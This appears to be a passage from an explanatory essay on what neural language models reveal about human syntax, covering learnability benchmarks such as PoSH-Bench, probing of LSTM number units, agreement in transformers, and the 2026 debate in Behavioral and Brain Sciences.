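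The overall winner scored 85% on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, and 80% when trained on 10 million words. The much larger Llama 2, trained on about two trillion words, scored 84%. People scored a few points higher than the best small models. Wilcox and colleagues also found that, on average, the submitted models did about as well on the parts of BLiMP that feature in debates about innateness, such as islands and question formation, as on the rest.

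These scores show that a good deal of syntax is learnable from 100 million words, but not that the small models know as much as Llama 2. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that the small models often produce repetitive and sometimes nonsensical text, so BLiMP evidently misses large differences in ability. The winner had also gone through its 100 million words more than 450 times, which no child does. A version that went through them only 20 times still scored 83%, so the repetition mattered less than one might expect. A bigger problem for the innateness debate is that nobody had removed the sentences that directly reveal the right rules.

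### Removing the direct evidence

Yang and colleagues removed from their training text every sentence that they classed as direct evidence for the rules tested by their benchmark, PoSH-Bench. It covers four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar: islands, yes/no questions, binding and "wanna". "Want to" can shrink to "wanna" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" is the one laughing. Direct evidence was rare even before filtering, at about 0.2% of the text for questions and 0.07% for binding. The filtered texts had 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech. They left the text of 100 million words unfiltered because it goes beyond early childhood.

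| Phenomenon | Example of an ungrammatical sentence | Transformer, 10 million words, filtered | Five-word counts, same text | Transformer, 100 million words, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | What did the girl see whether he likes? | 68.2% | 58.3% | 81.5% |
| Yes/no questions | Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 55.7% | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 52.8% | 45.3% | 73.1% |
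| "Wanna" | Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7% | 77.4% | 92.1% |

With 10 million words of training text, the transformers scored above the 50% expected from guessing on all four phenomena, and Yang and colleagues infer that the models had extracted hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. This is doubtful for questions and "wanna". The simple model that counts sequences of up to five words represents no hierarchy, yet it did better than the transformer on questions and equally well on "wanna". The evidence for structural learning is better for islands and binding, where the transformer scored higher than the simple model and improved with more text.

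The small transformers did worst on question formation, the classic example in this debate. When they were trained on 100 million words, their score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Scarcity of direct evidence does not seem to be the main obstacle, since restoring the filtered sentences at their natural rate left the score at 10 million words almost unchanged, at 55.0%. Children improve quickly. In an older experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, they formed such questions correctly 38% of the time between the ages of about three and four and a half, and 80% of the time in the following year or so. These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' scores, because the children produced questions while the models compared pairs of sentences, but the models showed no similar improvement.

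GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on each of the benchmark's nine subcategories, which shows that networks can get these sentences right, including the questions. But GPT-5.4's training went far beyond a child's experience, so we can't infer from its success whether a child's input is enough.

Yang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding biases to a small transformer trained on 10 million words. One version was first trained on nested brackets, to prepare it for hierarchical patterns. Another was trained to align its attention with the parse of each sentence. A third attended mainly to recent words at first and gradually took in more, to imitate a child's growing working memory. The parse-based version gave the best results on general grammar benchmarks and helped somewhat with questions and binding. The combination of brackets and limited memory worked best for islands. No bias helped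 consistently across the four phenomena.

This effect is much weaker than the one the tree-based networks showed in the zebra experiments. But Yang and colleagues tested only one implementation of each bias, so Linzen and Baroni's warning against concluding much from such failures still applies.

The kind of text could matter as well as the amount. Yang and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that child-like text works better than Wikipedia for questions, binding and "wanna". But in their raw scores for questions, transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia scored 60.4%, against 51.9% for the child-like text. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of text in English, French and German and found that Wikipedia gave better results in most cases. There is little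 evidence so far that speech to children would give networks help with syntax that other text lacks.

### Islands and their exceptions

The two sides cite different evidence about islands. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy rely on the tests in which language models respected islands. According to Yang and colleagues, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found that pretrained models are not sensitive to known exceptions to islands. One exception is the parasitic gap. In "Which report did you file without reading?", the gap after "reading" is inside an island, but the sentence is acceptable because there is another gap after "file". Without the gap after "file", the sentence is unacceptable, as in "Which report did you file the letter without reading?".

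The exceptions are a good test of what a model has learned. A model that only gives gaps a lower probability inside certain clauses would pass the usual island tests, but it must relate the two gaps to each other to handle parasitic gaps. But such sentences are rare, and a model may give them a low probability for that reason alone. Results for ordinary islands are also uncertain when models are trained on about as many words as a child hears. Yang and colleagues note that another group, using stricter tests, found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words had not learned that gaps cannot occur in "whether" clauses or in added clauses like "after seeing Jack".

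Failures by large models help nativists more than successes help their opponents. A nativist can answer a success by pointing out that the model was trained on far more language than a child encounters. Failure despite all that text is some evidence that a learner of the model's kind needs more than text, though a learner with different general biases might still learn from text alone. PoSH-Bench does not include parasitic gaps, so GPT-5.4's high scores on islands do not affect the dispute over parasitic gaps.

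## What happens inside the networks, and what it says about human grammar

Researchers can rarely tell from a network's answers whether it follows a general rule or a collection of separate heuristics, as the dispute over islands shows. They can also look inside the network and read the exact value of every unit after every word, which is more precise than any method of recording from a human brain. But these values are hard to interpret because they are hundreds or thousands of numbers with no labels.

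### What a network holds and what it uses

The usual tool is a diagnostic classifier, also called a probe. Researchers run a trained network on many sentences, save its hidden state for each as a vector, and label the vectors with a property such as "singular subject" or "plural subject". They then train a second classifier to predict the label from the vector. If this classifier succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain the information. Linzen and Baroni report that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) recovered the subject's number from a language model this way, and that Conneau and colleagues (2018) recovered the depth of a sentence's parse tree.

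Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) tests whether a network's word vectors encode a sentence's parse tree. In "The length of the forewings is", the verb is next to "forewings" but closer to "length" in the tree. Hewitt and Manning looked for a single way of measuring distance between word vectors that matches the distances in the tree. They found one for LSTMs and transformers, but not for simpler baselines.

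A network may hold information that it never uses. McCoy, Frank and Linzen showed this in 2018 with networks trained to form questions. They trained one classifier to identify the main clause's auxiliary and another to identify the first auxiliary. Both classifiers were highly accurate, regardless of which auxiliary the network used to form questions. A researcher who had tried only the main-clause classifier could have wrongly concluded that every network had learned the correct rule.

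Giulianelli and colleagues provided better evidence on subject-verb agreement. Their classifier was much less accurate on sentences where the language model chose the wrong verb form, so the number it decoded was at least correlated with the model's behavior. They also used the classifier to alter the model's internal state mid-sentence. This changed the verb form the model predicted, which shows that the prediction depends on the altered information.

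### Two units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined the English LSTM from the four-language agreement study. The network has 1,300 units in two layers. They switched off one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero, then retested agreement on hundreds of sentences of each type. Switching off a unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance for only two units, and only in sentences where a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb.

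| Sentence | Intact network | Without the "singular" unit | Without the "plural" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |

These two units behave much as the LSTM's equations would allow in the forewings sentence. The singular unit stores the number of a singular subject, and its add gate then closes almost completely to later nouns such as "cars". Just before the verb, its output gate opens, and the stored value makes singular verb forms more probable. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects.

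This only works if the gates open and close at the right words, so the network needs some record of the sentence's structure. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units whose activity predicts how many phrases are still open. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", that count climbs to six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". One of the units they found also tracks whether a phrase separates the main subject from its verb, and it has strong connections to the two number units. They concluded that the network uses real syntactic information to control agreement.

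The network also has a cruder back-up system. The researchers trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except the two number units, at the moment the network processed the subject. They then applied the same classifier at later words. It worked for a few words, but around "cars" it gave the opposite answer, scoring 0 where guessing would score 0.5, because these other units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Tracking the latest noun is enough for "The boy greets", which explains why losing a number unit does no harm there.

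The main findings held for versions of the model with other random starting weights and settings. They support Linzen and Baroni's view that networks combine real abstractions with rough shortcuts, which in this model are in different parts of the network.

### A prediction about people

The mechanism has an odd consequence for nested sentences. In Linzen and Baroni's example, "The kid that the parents of our neighbor like is tall", "is" agrees with "kid" and "like" agrees with "parents". The table shows whether each system should hold singular or plural.

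| After the word | Long-range units | Back-up units | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| kid | singular | singular | |
| parents | singular | plural | |
| neighbor | singular | singular | should be plural ("like") |
| like | singular | plural | should be singular ("is") |

When the network reaches "parents", its long-range system is already storing the number of "kid". The plural unit is free, but its gate normally blocks nouns that follow the main subject, since otherwise it would have stored "cars" earlier. Only the back-up units register "parents", and "neighbor" overwrites them three words later. The network should therefore wrongly predict "likes". It should still get "is" right, although "kid" is much farther from its verb than "parents" is.

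The difficulty arises only when something separates the inner subject from its verb. In Marvin and Linzen's sentence "The farmer that the parents love swims", the inner verb directly follows its subject, so the back-up units are enough. This fits their LSTM's score of 84% on such verbs.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction on an Italian LSTM and on Italian speakers. They first confirmed that the Italian network also relies on very few units for number, and found the same for grammatical gender. The speakers then had to spot agreement errors in nested and non-nested sentences with several nouns.

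The network failed on the inner verb as predicted. People also made more errors on the inner dependency than on the longer outer one, and their pattern of errors across conditions closely resembled the network's. But the effect was weaker in people, who stayed above chance on the embedded long-range dependencies, while the network erred so systematically that it fell below chance.

Baroni, who co-wrote both studies, suggests that people may also carry agreement features with a sparse mechanism. The result makes this worth investigating, since few would have guessed that the longer link is easier. But it also counts against the simplest version of the idea, because if people had room for only one number and otherwise went by the nearest noun, they should have fallen below chance too. They must have some additional way to track the inner subject, which the experiment does not identify.

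### Agreement inside transformers

A transformer has no running memory that one subject could fill up, so its handling of agreement needs a separate explanation. Graichen and colleagues describe a study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), who identified a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. When the researchers pushed the relevant activations for Spanish sentences toward those for English ones, the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural. This is evidence that the model handles agreement partly the same way in both languages.

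Such interventions are uncommon. Of the studies Graichen and colleagues reviewed, only 19% intervene on the model, while the rest only observe it. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, and the rate hardly varied between constructions. Yet models clearly handle some constructions better than others, so probing cannot be measuring how well a model uses what it encodes.

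Of the 140 studies that examine internal mechanisms, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But this figure relies on each paper's own assessment, and positive results are easier to publish. The studies also use more than 80 methods, and Graichen and colleagues found them too varied to combine into an account of how transformers process syntax. Researchers therefore know much more about what transformers encode than about how they use it.

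Several researchers have compared attention in transformers to cue-based retrieval, a theory of human memory. In this theory, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a noun with matching features, such as "subject" and "plural", and a similar noun can interfere with the search. Attention resembles this search because it compares queries with keys. LSTMs and transformers thus suggest different explanations of human agreement errors. An LSTM loses the inner subject's number in storage, while a transformer more likely retrieves the wrong noun.

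### Is grammar a set of tricks?

Lakretz and colleagues' experiment illustrates Linzen and Baroni's proposal to use networks as a source of hypotheses about human performance. People make agreement errors too, and they struggle with sentences that nest several clauses inside one another. If researchers know which shortcut causes an error in a network, they can check whether people make the same error under the same conditions.

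Linzen and Baroni also make a more ambitious suggestion about grammatical competence, the knowledge of a language as distinct from its imperfect use. On the traditional view, people know a rule that covers any depth of nesting, but limited memory keeps them from always applying it. Some linguists, including Culicover, Jackendoff and Adele Goldberg, see grammar as more like a collection of tricks that humans picked up during evolution. If they are right, people may simply have more and better tricks than networks do, and the difference would be one of quantity.

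The Italian results are compatible with both views. People may have stayed above chance because they know the full rule and apply it imperfectly, as the traditional view holds, or because their toolbox has one more trick or room in memory for one more number. Testing deeper nesting would not easily decide between the views, because both predict that accuracy will eventually collapse. But the traditional view also predicts that accuracy will recover if people get more time or can write things down, and the toolbox view would have to account for that recovery.

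Fox and Katzir (2024) argue that the comparison fails from the start, because people have an error-free competence underlying their error-prone performance, whereas a network has only the performance. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two linguists who study language models, reply that researchers never observe competence in people either, but infer it from behavior, including judgments of grammaticality, and could do the same for networks. They add that researchers can distinguish the knowledge in a network's vectors from how well a later step extracts it. Their reply answers the claim that the distinction between competence and performance makes no sense for networks, but it does not show that any particular network has a competence like the human one. The experiments with probes also show that information stored in a network may play no part in its behavior.

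### Networks as linguistic theories

In 2022, Baroni went further and proposed treating networks as linguistic theories in their own right. An untrained architecture would be a general theory, because it determines which grammars a learner can acquire. The same architecture trained on Italian would be a grammar of Italian, because it predicts which sentences an Italian speaker will accept. He expects such theories to complement traditional ones, arguing that symbolic grammars handle recursion elegantly, while networks should be better at the fuzzier parts of language, such as words with several related meanings or word-formation rules that apply only to some words.

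Baroni made the proposal because linguists were ignoring the field. In May 2021 he went through the 514 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2016 agreement experiment. Only 6 came from theoretical linguistics, compared with 4 from computational agriculture, and 3 of those 6 were opinion pieces, one of them by Linzen. He also checked 37 recent papers from LingBuzz, an archive of linguistics preprints, and found no references to deep learning. Both counts depend on what qualifies as theoretical linguistics, a term he says he applied broadly.

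The first of two obstacles Baroni names is that researchers do not commit to a model. At the 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop, a main venue for this work, 12 of 13 relevant papers analyzed LSTMs. Two years later, all 9 analyzed transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. The field had followed commercial technology to a very different design. This matters because a hypothesis drawn from one architecture may have no counterpart in the other, as the competing explanations of agreement errors show.

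The other obstacle is that researchers rarely understand how a network produces its behavior. Most studies check whether a network has learned a pattern that linguists already know, whereas a good theory also predicts something new. Baroni's example of how to do better is the work on number units, but it took about four years, and by the end many engineers considered the LSTM obsolete.

### The 2026 debate

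In 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the fullest exchange on these questions, with 25 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that they replace it. They regard language models as "model systems", like the animals that biologists study to learn about humans.

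Futrell and Mahowald expect some convergence between how neural networks and people process language, partly because of a precedent from vision. The layers of networks built to recognize objects turned out to resemble successive stages of the primate visual system. One proposed explanation, the contravariance principle, is that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so different systems tend to find similar ones. For language, Futrell and Mahowald cite Lakretz and colleagues' experiment as a correct prediction about people. The prediction was right about which verb is harder but wrong about how badly people would do.

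They also defend the reality of grammatical structure. A neuron-by-neuron account of verb agreement that never mentioned subjects might be accurate but would miss the pattern, just as a physics of atoms might predict a person's walk to a coffee shop without mentioning that the person wanted coffee. This position is more modest than Baroni's because it keeps linguistic theory as the best description and treats the network as something for that theory to describe.

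Johan Bolhuis and colleagues wrote the most hostile commentary, calling large language models "useless for linguistics". They argue that the models calculate probabilities over strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures recursively. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald call this the "String Statistics Strawman". They point out that probabilistic grammars can be hierarchical, and that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sound do not represent only sound. This refutes the claim that models could not have hierarchical structure in principle. Whether they have it is an empirical question, and the interventions on number in LSTMs and Gemma 2B are evidence that some do.

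Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that language models learn "impossible" languages, which no human community could have, as easily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues (2024), including Futrell and Mahowald, had trained models on English and on distorted versions of it, such as one with a marker exactly four tokens away from the verb. The models learned real English faster than every distorted version. Critics answer that the worst results came from randomly shuffled text, which is not a language, and that the other differences were small. They also cite two studies in which models learned reversed English as well as normal English. But reversal keeps words grouped into the same phrases, so it is a poor test of a preference for hierarchy. The evidence from humans is also mixed. In one experiment that both sides cite, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and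 quickly as the real language, though their brain activity differed.

An objection from Icelandic is harder to dismiss. Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues tested language models from 2024 on a pattern of gender agreement. Speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model reached 57% accuracy, and almost all the others were below chance. Children master the pattern after hearing at most about 20 million words, presumably far fewer than the models' Icelandic training text contained. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the research is too focused on English, but say it would be astonishing if general-purpose learners could learn English and not other languages. That is a fair point about what is learnable in principle, and newer models may do better on Icelandic. But a theory of human language has to work for Icelandic too, and their argument doesn't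 explain why these models failed on a common and regular pattern.

The commentators also question whether the models' success favors any one theory of grammar. Futrell and Mahowald think it strengthens usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from patterns of use and its categories lack sharp boundaries. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Papadimitriou and colleagues, in which the subjects of passive and intransitive verbs looked less subject-like than those of active transitive verbs. This is close to the toolbox view. McCoy objects that networks may succeed because they have learned the formal structures that generative linguists propose. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics. If that is possible, a model's success at producing language cannot show which theory is right, and researchers have to find out which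 representations the model uses.

Philip Resnik is willing to use language models as tools but denies that they are cognitive models. He considers three levels at which one system can explain another: the task it performs, the steps it takes, and the physical machinery. Silicon chips are not neurons, and performing the same task well does not show that two systems take the same steps. For example, sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Resnik also imagines aliens who learn to write by reading every text on Earth, and asks why anyone would expect their minds to work like ours.

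Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks they could examine freely. The scientists would find out what hunting requires and which of their assumptions held only for dolphins. This is a good defense of studying language models, but it gives up much of what Resnik disputes, because the sharks would be just as useful if they worked quite differently. The case for calling a network a cognitive model depends on whether it has converged on the same mechanisms as people. Researchers have to show this one mechanism at a time, as Lakretz and colleagues tried to do for agreement.
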